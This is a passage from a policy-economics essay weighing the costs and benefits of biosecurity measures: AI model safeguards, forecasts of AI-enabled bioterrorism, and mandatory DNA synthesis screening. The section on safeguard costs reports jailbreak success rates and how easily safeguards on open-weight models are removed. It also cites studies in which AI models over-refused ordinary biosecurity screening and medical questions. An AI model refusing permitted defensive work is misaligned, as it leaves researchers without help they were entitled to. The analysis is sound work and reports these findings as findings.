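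About 700,000 of the 18.6 million would be Americans. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth of its current level would therefore avoid about 7,000 American deaths. With a VSL of $7 million and a 3 percent discount rate, this would be worth $5 billion. Lowering the risk of extinction by the same proportion would be worth about $300 million.

These values are based on all the deaths happening in 2100, when they are discounted by 90 percent. If the risk were spread evenly over the years until then, each value would be about four times as large.

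Shulman and Thornley's 0.1-point reduction in risk also looks less modest when compared with the tournament's forecasts. Across all causes, those forecasts work out to about 1.2 percent per decade for the death of a tenth of humanity and 0.13 percent for extinction. The risk of an event that kills 5 billion people must lie between the two. To lower it by 0.1 points, the package would have to remove at least a twelfth of the total risk, and perhaps as much as three-quarters.

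### Where the method breaks down

Estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) are based on people's choices to accept or avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not necessarily pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Most people don't have $10 million, though many would give up everything they own. Martin and Pindyck also note that a VSL multiplied by a country's population can easily exceed the value of everything the country will produce in the next 40 years. For the United States, a VSL of $10 million per person adds up to more than a century of current GDP.

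This isn't a serious problem for the hypothetical program at the start of this section, which costs less than $1,000 per person if it passes the test. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost each American about $1,200 over a decade. The method becomes doubtful when risks are so large that people would have to give up much of their income to avoid them.

Another limitation is that the VSL rises with income, because richer people can pay more for safety. A poor country's government will therefore put a lower value on its citizens' lives if it uses its own country's figure. Small countries also have fewer people who would benefit. A country with a fifth of America's population and a fifth of its VSL, which is roughly how one critic described Britain, would get a twenty-fifth of the benefit. If it paid the whole package's $400 billion cost alone, its benefit would be $26 billion in the cautious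 calculation and about $320 billion even in the more realistic one.

That country would probably never pay for the whole package alone, since a pandemic that starts anywhere can spread everywhere and governments could share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure too expensive for the United States but worthwhile for a coalition. Each member of the coalition would still be tempted to let the others pay.

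Official appraisals may also leave out benefits to foreigners. Shulman and Thornley argue for including them and point out that the Biden administration counted foreign harm when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions. In the calculation based on the tournament forecasts, cutting the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% is worth $5 billion to Americans, but $130 billion to the world if every life is valued at the American rate.

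### Several catastrophes at once

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) explains why a government that assesses each threat separately can approve too many programs, even if every estimate is correct.

In their simplest example, two future catastrophes are certain unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. People would give up 40 percent of their consumption, now and later, to prevent either one. Preventing each costs 35 percent, so each program is worthwhile when considered alone. But people would give up only 60 percent to prevent both, because each further sacrifice hurts more when they have less left. After giving up 40 percent for the first, they would give up only a third of what remains for the second, which is less than the 35 percent it costs. The best choice is therefore to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other.

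In the example, a second threat can also make preventing the first more valuable. People would give up 33 percent to prevent one of the catastrophes if it were the only one, but 40 percent when the other also threatens them, because a loss is more painful to people who may already be poor. In Thorstad's extinction calculations, by contrast, other threats made prevention less valuable, because they might kill the people it had saved.

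Martin and Pindyck then applied the theory to seven catastrophes, with numbers they call "speculative and largely illustrative". They assumed that a bioterrorist attack occurs every 25 years on average and does as much harm as losing about 3 percent of consumption. Preventing such attacks is worth 4.7 percent of consumption and costs 3 percent. Preventing a "mega-virus" on the scale of the 1918 flu is worth 15.9 percent and costs 2 percent. With these numbers, society should prevent both.

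Assuming that people dislike large losses more strongly raised the value of preventing bioterrorism, considered on its own, to 7.9 percent, but bioterrorism dropped off the list of threats worth preventing. The virus, nuclear terrorism, floods and a climate catastrophe stayed on the list, and after paying to avert those, society did better to keep its remaining money.

This correction matters only when programs are large compared with the economy or when there are many of them. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $40 billion a year, roughly 0.14 percent of American GDP, so it would hardly change what people can afford to spend on other threats.

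### How far the method can go

Some economists have used the VSL to justify far larger sums. Martin and Pindyck (2019) estimated that eliminating pandemics like the 1918 flu would be worth about 10 percent of consumption every year. Their estimate falls by about half if the VSL is three times lifetime consumption instead of seven. It also assumes the threat is removed completely, which no known program could do.

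The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones includes viruses designed with AI among the dangers but doesn't estimate their share of the risk.

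His model calculates how much of their income people would spend over ten years to reduce a risk that arrives at the end of that period. In the baseline, the risk of extinction is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. People who care only about themselves should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

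Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for each input. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or the spending did too little to reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly found in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of consumption each year to escape the risk from AI, even if the probability is near the bottom of the range that AI experts give. Their comparison assumes that the money removes the risk entirely, so it gives the most that safety could be worth, not the amount a government should spend.

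With his other baseline assumptions, Jones's model implies that no broad spending on biosecurity is worthwhile if the risk is below roughly 0.3 percent per decade. Because only people now alive count, this risk is in effect each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe, so the model can also cover catastrophes that leave survivors. The tournament's 18.6 million expected deaths imply a risk from biological catastrophe of at least 0.02 percent per decade, far below the threshold.

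But Jones assumes that spending removes little risk. In Jones's baseline, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, about 1.4 percent of a year's GDP, would remove about 0.5 percent of the total risk. Shulman and Thornley assume it would remove about 5 percent. If they are right, the threshold drops to about 0.03 percent per decade, which is close to the tournament's floor for biological risk. Disagreement about how much risk each dollar removes may therefore matter as much as disagreement about the size of the risk.

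### A lower estimate from the historical record

Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of epidemic/pandemic preparedness*, applied the death rate from epidemics between 1500 and 2023 to today's population, which gives 1.61 million expected deaths a year. At 42.4 disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) per death, the expected loss is 68.2 million DALYs a year. The DALY is close to the QALY but counts healthy years lost rather than gained. Grilo's analysis uses neither the VSL nor forecasts of unprecedented disasters.

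He then assumed that spending $1 billion a year removes 3.46 percent of this loss, which works out to about $420 per DALY. He estimates that GiveWell's top charities are 4.12 times as cost-effective.

As with Thorstad's figures, this comparison matters more to a philanthropist than to a government, since $420 is less than 1/200 of the $100,000 benchmark. Grilo's estimate isn't independent evidence that preparedness works, because one of the several estimates he combined to get the 3.46 percent is based on the 20 percent that Millett and Snyder-Beattie took from the World Bank. The 3.46 percent also can't hold for large budgets, since at that rate $29 billion a year would remove the whole risk.

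This estimate does not include a term for AI, but it is a useful baseline. Expected deaths from epidemics would have to rise from 1.6 million to about 6.6 million a year for preparedness to match the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities, assuming the same spending still prevented the same share of deaths. A 1 percent annual chance of an engineered pandemic that killed 500 million people would add those 5 million expected deaths a year.

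## What do safeguards on AI models cost, and how much risk do they remove?

A safeguard on an AI model can remove only the biological risk that AI adds. To judge its cost-effectiveness, an analyst needs to know what it costs and how likely a catastrophe is with and without it. Researchers have begun to estimate the probabilities, and most of the cost figures come from the companies that build the models.

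### What forecasters expect

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to forecast the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. That death toll is a thousandth of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's threshold for a global catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the earlier tournament on existential risks, also ran this study. Participants also forecast how the risk would change if AI reached various levels of skill, and if companies and governments responded.

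| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

The 0.3 percent figure includes whatever AI the experts expected by 2028, so it is not a forecast for a world without AI. Most of them thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched them. RAND Europe has since used the 1.5 percent figure in its work on screening DNA orders.

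Safeguards and screening together remove 0.85 percentage points of risk, about nine-tenths of what AI added. It is unclear how much of this to credit to the safeguards, because the 0.4 percent estimate covers both measures at once. The safeguards also went well beyond filtering what a chatbot says. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine a rule that all frontier models must be proprietary, which would stop companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models (the numbers needed to run a model independently). The estimate assumes both measures are in force, but in the United States safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary and screening doesn't bind the whole private market, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard.

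Forecasts also vary widely around the medians. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question, but counted accidental as well as deliberate outbreaks and added any that did $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less and another quarter gave 1 percent or more. The two groups' estimates differed at least 200-fold before safeguards were mentioned.

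The median was still 0.3 percent, which is also odd. AI had passed the virology test by then, so the first study's conditional forecast would suggest something closer to 1.5 percent. The two panels differed, which may explain some of the gap, but perhaps people also give more weight to a hypothetical test result than to a real one.

### From test results to deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to work out what such test results mean in deaths. His report for GovAI covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organization, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. He defines three thresholds that a future AI system might cross:

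- **Lab Coach:** in a randomized trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points.
- **Ops Coach:** AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory.
- **Virus Discovery:** experts design a pathogen that such a panel thinks would probably cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19.

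Righetti's model multiplies six numbers. The first four are the number of people with the relevant education and money, the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles such as the police, and the share who would try in a given year. The last two are the chance that a release grows into an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. He estimated the number of people mainly from graduation statistics and the deaths from past natural epidemics. For the other four he relied on terrorism cases, interviews and the Williams survey, and he considers the evidence on motive especially weak.

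He gives no separate figure for each threshold, because the barriers reinforce one another. Instead he estimates the risk when AI crosses two of them, and then all three, with no new safeguards in place:

| | Baseline | Lab Coach and Ops Coach | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% | 0.17% to 15% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |
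| 90% range | 146 to 35,000 | 1,000 to 305,000 | 4,000 to 985,000 |
| Added harm per year | | about $100 billion | about $440 billion |

The harm counts deaths only, at a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $8.75 million.

When his central values are multiplied together, people with PhDs in laboratory biology account for about three-quarters of the risk at the baseline. Once AI can coach people in the laboratory, science graduates without such a PhD account for about 60 percent, because there are some 20 million of them and only about 150,000 people with the PhD. So a safeguard that stopped only novices would remove little of the risk at the baseline but a lot of it in the second scenario.

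Nearly half of the increase in risk that Righetti estimates depends on his assumption that people without a relevant PhD would be twice as likely to attempt an attack if they knew that AI could help them. Without that assumption, his central values give a risk of about 0.7 percent a year instead of 1.1 percent. Laboratory trials can't test the assumption because they measure skill, and the assumption is about motive.

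The death figures may be too low for a cost-effectiveness estimate, which needs the mean number of deaths. They are medians from a simulation, and a few extremely deadly outcomes pull the mean above the median. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, the mean in the second scenario is about four times the median. The model also leaves out states, larger groups and accidents, which lowers the figures further.

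Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. In the second scenario, their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year, and the number of deaths they expected rose from 2,000 to 8,000. These estimates are only partly reassuring, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft first, which may have anchored them, and five of them were recommended from the Williams survey, which he also co-wrote.

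### What the safeguards cost

AI companies protect their chatbots partly with classifiers, separate AI programs that check what users ask and what the chatbot answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports tests of the company's first version against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering a request it should refuse. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, a 95 percent reduction. This reduction isn't the same as R, the share of risk removed, because most jailbreaks would never lead to an attack and someone who fails with one model can try another.

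Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that the classifiers raised the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7 percent. The estimate is based on how much text each classifier would have to process in a sample of 1,000 real exchanges. With the classifiers, Claude also refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic.

The cost then fell steeply. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a check that needs very little computing covers all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This adds about 1 percent to computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system refuses 0.05 percent of production traffic and held up well in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it. OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to decide what a slower system should examine, according to *Exstill* (2026),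 a paper on screening AI traffic. A biosecurity estimate should exclude the significant computing cost OpenAI has mentioned for another kind of monitoring, which looks for misbehavior by the AI itself.

All of these figures are self-reported, and the refusal rate for biologists could be much higher than the average, because most people don't ask chatbots about biology. If 1 percent of queries concerned biology and every mistaken refusal fell on those, an overall rate of 0.05 percent would mean that 5 percent of biology queries were mistakenly refused.

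Outside tests suggest that some biology users face more refusals than the average Anthropic reports, which is under 5 percent of sessions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that the model refused far more often than that when asked to diagnose ordinary inherited metabolic diseases or answer questions from medical board exams. The tests could not show whether the biology classifier was responsible.

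*BioFirewall* (2026) covers a test in which models screened biological sequences for danger:

| Model | Refused to assess toxins | Refused to assess harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Screening is defensive work, so these refusals obstructed biosecurity. Opus refused nearly as many of the toxins as Sonnet did but less than a fifth as many of the harmless sequences, which suggests that much of this obstruction is avoidable.

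Managed access for vetted researchers can reduce mistaken refusals, but someone must check each applicant's identity and purpose, and the applicant must wait. Anthropic's percentages for computing don't include this burden, the salaries of the people who build classifiers and investigate suspicious users, or the tests that precede each release. An analyst has to guess at those amounts, some of which are probably small. For example, 1,700 hours of attempted break-ins would cost $340,000 at an assumed $200 an hour.

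### A worked example

The survey's probabilities are enough for a rough benefit-cost ratio if we invent the remaining inputs. Suppose AI has enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and an epidemic would kill a million people. Safeguards and screening together would lower the annual risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, avoiding 8,500 expected deaths a year. If we attribute half of that reduction to the safeguards, they avoid 4,250 deaths a year. At a value of $10 million per statistical life for everyone in the world, the benefit is $42.5 billion a year.

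We assume that the industry spends $100 billion a year running its models, so classifiers cost $1 billion at 1 percent of that spending. We also assume $500 million for staff, evaluations and managed access, and another $500 million for useful work lost to refusals. The total cost is $2 billion, and the benefit-cost ratio is about 21.

| Change to the example | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
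| Safeguards get a tenth of the credit instead of half | 4.3 |
| Refusals cost $5 billion instead of $500 million | 6.5 |
| An epidemic kills 100,000 people, the survey's minimum | 2.1 |
| Classifiers add 23.7% to computing, as in Anthropic's first version | 1.7 |

The safeguards pass in every row, but the margin is small in the last two, where they can easily fail if several assumptions are wrong at once. The $5 billion cost is plausible, because society would lose that much if refusals made $250 billion of research 2 percent less productive.

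The example also omits what researchers and businesses would lose if they could no longer download and adapt frontier models. This loss should be counted because the experts assumed that no frontier model has open weights, and it could be larger than all the other costs.

### Can AI already make novices dangerous?

The example starts by assuming that half of non-experts can make a virus, which is far from anything researchers have observed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do this kind of work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. All could use the internet. About half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic,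 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore measured roughly the most that classifiers could have prevented among such users.

People with AI did no better on the main measure, completing all three core tasks, so safeguards would have had no added success to prevent. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 69 percent compared with 55 percent in the other group, and tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

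So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The trial provides better evidence about large effects. A standard confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends to about 7 percentage points in AI's favor, which is below Righetti's Lab Coach threshold of 10 points for a harder task. Mid-2025 models had therefore probably not crossed that threshold.

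Results on computer-based tasks are very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in their trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

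The trial doesn't show what newer models would do. Its participants had four hours of training in using AI, and both the models and people's skill with them have improved since. Forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, but they overestimated how many of the AI group would complete the core tasks, predicting 27 percent.

Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again after the trial. Among those who responded, the median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Before they knew the result, the forecasters had also estimated the risk if a future trial found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. That finding would raise their median estimate from 0.3 to 0.7 percent,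 so a fivefold increase in laboratory success only about doubled the estimated risk.

These forecasts change the worked example considerably. If AI adds 0.4 percentage points of risk and safeguards remove half of that, they avoid 2,000 expected deaths a year and the benefit-cost ratio is 10. If AI currently accounts for only a tenth of the 0.2 percent risk, removing half of that share avoids 100 expected deaths a year and the ratio is 0.5. At a cost of $2 billion, safeguards must remove 0.02 percentage points of risk a year to break even.

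A company could try to save money by adding classifiers only after a trial finds serious uplift. This is possible with a closed model, which runs on the company's own computers, though people could misuse the model before the trial produced a result. It doesn't work with open weights, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### How long does the protection last?

Open-weight models tend to match the abilities of closed ones within months. Someone refused by a closed model can then use an open one, and RAND's researchers found that safeguards on open models are easy to remove. Even perfect safeguards on every closed model would therefore not reduce AI-related risk below the level that open models make possible.

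The benefit of safeguards on closed models depends on how fast the risk is growing and how far open models lag behind. If the risk from the best available AI doubles every year and open models are six months behind, open models carry about 71 percent of the risk that the best closed models would carry without safeguards. Perfect safeguards on closed models then remove at most 29 percent of the risk. With a lag of three months they remove at most 16 percent, and with a lag of a year, 50 percent. If the risk stops growing, the benefit disappears as soon as open models catch up. In the scenario with 0.4 percentage points of added risk, a six-month lag cuts the benefit from $20 billion to about $12 billion a year, which is still six times the assumed cost.

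This calculation assumes that everyone who meets a refusal switches to an open model without losing anything. Many would-be attackers may give up instead. Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots, surveys and other evidence that, of the people willing to spend a month on such a project, about 32 percent would continue for three months, 16 percent for six and 8 percent for twelve. A safeguard that takes weeks of extra work to get around may therefore still prevent attacks. The delay also gives governments time to build other defenses.

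Classifiers on chatbots don't cover specialized biological AI tools, which scientists use for tasks such as designing proteins. Most of these tools have open weights, and only 3 percent of 375 surveyed have any safeguards, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report. Novices would find many of the tools hard to use, so they matter more for skilled attackers, who could use them to make a pathogen deadlier.

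Righetti mentions that filtering dangerous material from training data could also protect open models. A model that never learned the material can't repeat it, whoever runs it. The developer would pay for the filtering once per model rather than on every query, but legitimate researchers who download the model would lose the same knowledge, and managed access could not restore it.

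## Does mandatory screening of DNA orders pay if attackers can buy elsewhere?

Someone who learns from an AI model how to make a virus still has to obtain its genetic material. Companies make DNA and RNA to order and ship it to laboratories around the world. Synthesis screening, in which these companies check orders and customers, can stop a dangerous order before it ships. Many large companies already screen voluntarily, but *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an expert estimate that 20 percent of orders still go unchecked.

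Several governments are considering laws that would make screening of DNA orders compulsory. Two cost-benefit studies, one for the UK and one for the EU, conclude that such a law would be worth its cost, even though a refused buyer can order from a country without one.

### Two studies built on one model

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the first study in December 2025. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening for the UK*, Fady, Nelson and colleagues (2025) found that mandatory screening would bring about £3.50 of benefits for every £1 spent. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the American think tank Institute for Progress, gives the net benefit as £150 million a year over 20 years. Together, the figures imply costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million.

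RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (Zakaria, Franchi and colleagues, March 2026) estimated a return of about €6 for every €1. It adapted the British model to the EU's market and laws, and Richard Bruns is an author of both studies. The agreement between the two studies is therefore weak confirmation, since a mistake in the British model could affect both results.

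According to RAND's summary, Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of biosecurity work, commissioned the European study. Sentinel Bio employees also wrote the IFP guide, which calls for mandatory screening. RAND says funders have no influence on its findings, but two of the main analyses of this policy have ties to an organization that wants it adopted.

RAND compares three options over ten years: a law that binds every seller and professional buyer in the EU, a rule that applies only to research funded by EU grants, and voluntary guidance. It counts only harm to the EU and measures what each option would add to existing screening. It converts health losses into money using quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) and discounts at 4 percent a year. More than 200 inputs are uncertain, so RAND ran 1,000 simulations with different values for them.

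AI enters this calculation mainly through the assumed chance of a pandemic, which RAND takes from a survey about the effects of AI.

### From a pandemic to a benefit

RAND estimates the benefit of each option by multiplying the yearly chance of a harmful event, the harm it would do, the share of such events that would begin with a DNA order in the EU, and the share of those that screening would stop. Most of the benefit comes from preventing pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 or the 1918 flu. The rest comes from preventing smaller epidemics, damage to farming and attacks with agents that don't spread.

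RAND puts the chance of a large human-caused pandemic at 1 percent in 2027, rising as the DNA market grows. Such a pandemic would cost the EU €12 trillion to €28 trillion in economic damage and lost health. At the midpoint of €20 trillion, the expected loss for 2027 is €200 billion. RAND attributes about half of the risk to accidents and half to attacks, so each accounts for roughly €100 billion.

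Only a small part of that loss would involve DNA ordered in the EU. RAND estimates that a mandatory law would stop 35 percent of attacks, which would be worth €1.8 billion in 2027. These figures imply an expected loss of about €5 billion from attacks that use the EU market, or 5 percent of the €100 billion. Preventing accidents would be worth another €1.2 billion. In total, the law would remove about 1.5 percent of the EU's expected loss from human-caused pandemics, though this is a rough reconstruction from averages. Because the law would cost only €420 million that year, it would pass a cost-benefit test despite its very small R.

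The following table gives RAND's yearly averages over the decade in millions of euros. The brackets show the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulations.

| | Mandatory law | Rule tied to EU grants | Voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks stopped | 35% (23% to 49%) | 6% (2% to 11%) | 1% (0% to 3%) |
| Benefit from fewer accidents | 1,800 (100 to 7,200) | 550 (20 to 2,190) | 100 (0 to 450) |
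| Benefit from fewer attacks | 2,300 (100 to 8,300) | 370 (20 to 1,410) | 75 (−2 to 325) |
| Total benefit | 4,100 (300 to 14,800) | 920 (50 to 3,390) | 180 (0 to 770) |
| Total cost | 660 (150 to 1,710) | 140 (50 to 300) | 38 (18 to 72) |
| Net benefit | 3,500 (−400 to 14,000) | 780 (−70 to 3,250) | 140 (−40 to 720) |

RAND's summary wrongly gives the mandatory law's average net benefit as €4.6 billion a year. In the detailed results, the average is €3.5 billion, and €4.6 billion is the net benefit in 2036, the last and best year. The summary's figures for the other two options, €1.1 billion and €193 million, are also for 2036. The law's benefit-cost ratio is about 6 in either case, because costs grow along with benefits.

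Moving from the grant rule to the law would add about €3.2 billion of benefits for about €520 million, so the additional spending would return about six times its cost. The grant rule's slightly higher benefit-cost ratio (6.6, compared with 6.2 for the law) is therefore not a reason to prefer it.

In about 7 percent of the simulations, costs exceed benefits. This is the chance that the law would cost more than it is worth on average, given the uncertainties that RAND included. The other 93 percent is not the chance that the law prevents a disaster. In most years it would prevent nothing, and the EU would still pay for it.

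### Attackers and accidents

RAND divides attackers into two types. Naive attackers don't know about screening and order from any seller, so the attack ends if that seller screens and the check works. Strategic attackers know about screening and look for ways around it, including sellers abroad. Their search takes time and money and may leave them with worse material, and they give up if they run out of safe options. RAND doesn't separately estimate the chance that the police catch them during the search.

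In RAND's model, about 65 percent of attacks would still succeed under a mandatory screening law, mostly with DNA from foreign sellers, so most attackers could indeed buy elsewhere.

The objection that attackers can buy elsewhere doesn't apply to accidents. Someone who orders a dangerous sequence by mistake has no reason to look for a seller that doesn't screen, and neither does someone who doesn't realize that an experiment is reckless. RAND assumes that about half of the accident risk comes from laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens, which screening wouldn't affect. It assumes that screening would stop almost all the other accidents that begin with an order.

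On RAND's figures, the accidents prevented are worth €1.8 billion a year on average, 2.7 times the cost of the law, so the law would pay for itself even if every attacker bought elsewhere. The attacks prevented are worth 3.5 times the cost, so they would also justify the law on their own.

The accident estimate is open to doubt because someone outside an approved laboratory would have to turn the DNA into a live, contagious pathogen without intending harm. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that few amateurs could do this. Trained scientists in unsuitable laboratories seem a more plausible source of accidents. Screening would prevent such accidents only if sellers checked customers' facilities as well as their identities.

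The table also suggests that accidents and attacks respond differently to partial coverage. The grant rule would achieve 31 percent of the law's benefit from fewer accidents but only 16 percent of its benefit from fewer attacks. Each additional order that a seller checks might reveal a mistake, whereas a strategic attacker has difficulty buying only when few unscreened sellers are left.

### Why lost research costs the most

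Governments would pay very little for a mandatory law. Almost all of the cost would fall on sellers and researchers:

| Cost of the mandatory law | Yearly average (€ million) | Range (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost research | 310 | 10 to 1,080 |
| Screening by sellers | 270 | 30 to 870 |
| Paperwork for researchers | 69 | 28 to 133 |
| Enforcement by member states | 17 | 10 to 27 |
| EU administration | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.6 |

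Software that compares sequences with a database is cheap, and some of it is free. The main expense is skilled staff to review suspicious orders and check that customers are legitimate. RAND assumes a cost of €100 for each suspicious order, although some companies report spending about $20 on a customer check. IFP cites a study in which a check with AI assistance cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer. RAND also adds legal and administrative costs of roughly one to three times the direct cost of screening, based on Canadian data about how regulation affects productivity.

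Lost research costs even more because an experiment can be worth far more than the DNA it uses. RAND assumes that biological research is worth 50 to 300 times what it costs, and that the EU receives a share of this value in proportion to its share of world GDP. If a laboratory moves abroad, the EU also loses tax revenue and well-paid jobs. Some lost orders cost less because the researchers would make the DNA themselves or find another source. Across all these cases, RAND puts the average loss at €1,000 per order, with a range from €100 to €3,100.

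Wrongly refused orders would account for at most a sixth of the research lost to mandatory screening. RAND expects sellers to flag 0.5 to 4 percent of orders and to release 95 to 99 percent of those after a review. It estimates that sellers would wrongly refuse 0.01 to 0.11 percent of orders. A larger share, 0.6 percent, would never reach an EU seller because researchers would worry about legal trouble, be unable to afford the higher prices or leave the EU.

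The 0.6 percent is partly a judgment from interviews, and RAND interviewed only three sellers and one user of synthetic DNA. Still, it seems to err on the high side. RAND calculates that a law would make ordering DNA about 20 percent more expensive, but DNA usually makes up less than 1 percent of a research budget, so total research costs would rise by at most 0.2 percent. Research would have to be very sensitive to cost to shrink by 0.6 percent as a result. However, RAND doesn't fully count long-term effects on innovation and competitiveness, which could be larger than the immediate loss.

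Even if AI cut sellers' costs by nine-tenths, the law would still cost about €420 million a year. Clearer rules might reduce several of the costs at once. Nearly all the sellers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed said that the biggest cost of screening is uncertainty about what counts as good enough. Sellers don't know how much to invest, and scientists don't know which orders sellers will question or what documents they will need. Hovde and colleagues suggest giving sellers a secure list of institutions already registered to work with dangerous pathogens, so that researchers there don't have to prove their legitimacy again.

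### Does the probability match the harm?

The survey by Williams and colleagues asked about any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, which is about a seventieth of COVID-19's confirmed death toll. But RAND describes the survey as giving a 1.5 percent yearly chance of an event roughly as harmful as COVID-19. RAND lowers the probability to 1 percent for 2027 but keeps the harm at COVID-19's level.

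An epidemic that kills at least 7 million people, as COVID-19 did, must be less likely than one that kills at least 100,000, the survey's minimum. If human-caused epidemics follow the power law that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for terrorism, about one in eight of those that reach the minimum would kill at least 7 million. That would reduce the 1.5 percent to about 0.2 percent.

This doesn't mean that RAND's benefits are eight times too high. Smaller epidemics also do harm, and a few could be much worse than COVID-19. The calculation needs the average harm of all epidemics that the survey's probability covers, and that average is very uncertain. The table keeps RAND's probability of 1 percent and assumes that harm is proportional to deaths:

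| Average deaths per epidemic | Source of the figure | Benefit-cost ratio of the EU law |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | The survey's minimum | 0.1 |
| 1.3 million | Righetti's central estimates for lone attackers whom AI can coach | 1.2 |
| 3.4 million | Power law, if no epidemic can kill more than 100 million | 3.0 |
| 7 million | COVID-19, as RAND assumes | 6.2 |
| 11 million | Power law, if an epidemic can kill up to a billion | 10 |

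RAND's figure is therefore not clearly too high, but it depends on rare epidemics that kill far more people than the survey's minimum. If most epidemics killed a few hundred thousand people and none killed many millions, the law would fail the test.

The choice of probability is a separate problem. The 1.5 percent was a forecast for AI that matches top virologists, but a later panel gave only 0.3 percent after AI had reached that level. Using 0.3 percent instead of RAND's 1 percent lowers the ratio from 6.2 to 1.9. Also assuming an average of 3.4 million deaths lowers it to 0.9. With these two fairly modest changes, the law costs slightly more than it saves the EU. The law could still be worthwhile for the world as a whole, because RAND leaves out the harm that a pandemic from a European laboratory would do outside the EU.

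### How many sellers have to screen?

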